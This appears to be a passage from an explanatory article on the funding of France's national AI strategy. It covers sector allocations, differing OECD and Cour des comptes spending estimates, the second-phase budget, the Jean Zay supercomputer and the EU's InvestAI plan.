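| Sector | Examples | Reported sums | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
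| Health | Health Data Hub | About €80 million in the first phase | Cour des comptes |
| Environment | Franco-German research on risks and crises; AI that uses less energy | €17.5 million; about €40 million | OECD |
| Transport and mobility | Research on autonomous vehicles, including safety testing | Over €100 million | OECD |
| Defence and security | ARTEMIS.IA, a data platform that military intelligence has used since 2023 | €366 million for the whole sector in the first phase | Cour des comptes |

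Defence received the most money that can be clearly identified, but the armed forces ministry ran that work separately from the rest of the strategy. The OECD leaves defence out of its list of priority sectors and adds agriculture and the public sector. It also says that half the funding of a €5.7 billion digital health strategy went to AI, but these figures should be treated with caution because that amount would exceed the budget of either phase of the national AI strategy.

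Estimates of total spending also differ. The OECD puts the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.85 billion, while the Cour des comptes could find less than €1.3 billion in actual commitments and says ministries had great difficulty reconstructing the figures. Research received €588 million, more than planned. The economic strand, which paid for the AI Challenges, fell from a planned €390 million to €114 million, and higher education outside doctorates received none of its planned €128 million. Villani's decision to publish no costings left no baseline for judging whether a proposal had received enough money, though it cannot explain all these discrepancies.

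The second phase was no longer organised around the four sectors. Its budget of €1.06 billion went mainly to research and training, with smaller shares for generative AI and for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy systems. Only €10 million, about 1%, was for helping businesses adopt AI. Ezratty's complaint in 2018 that the report's industrial policy was thin applies even more strongly to this budget. The auditors found gains elsewhere, including more than 1,000 French AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021.

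The Jean Zay supercomputer opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops (16 million billion calculations a second), when the American supercomputer Summit had 200. France had more than doubled its capacity by June 2022, but demand exceeded supply after every extension.

The auditors found that French and European policy were hard to fit together in the first phase, beyond the funding itself. The European Commission scaled up its plans in February 2025 with InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. That is much closer to the level of investment Villani had called for, but when the auditors reported in November 2025, delivery still depended on the EU's next long-term budget.
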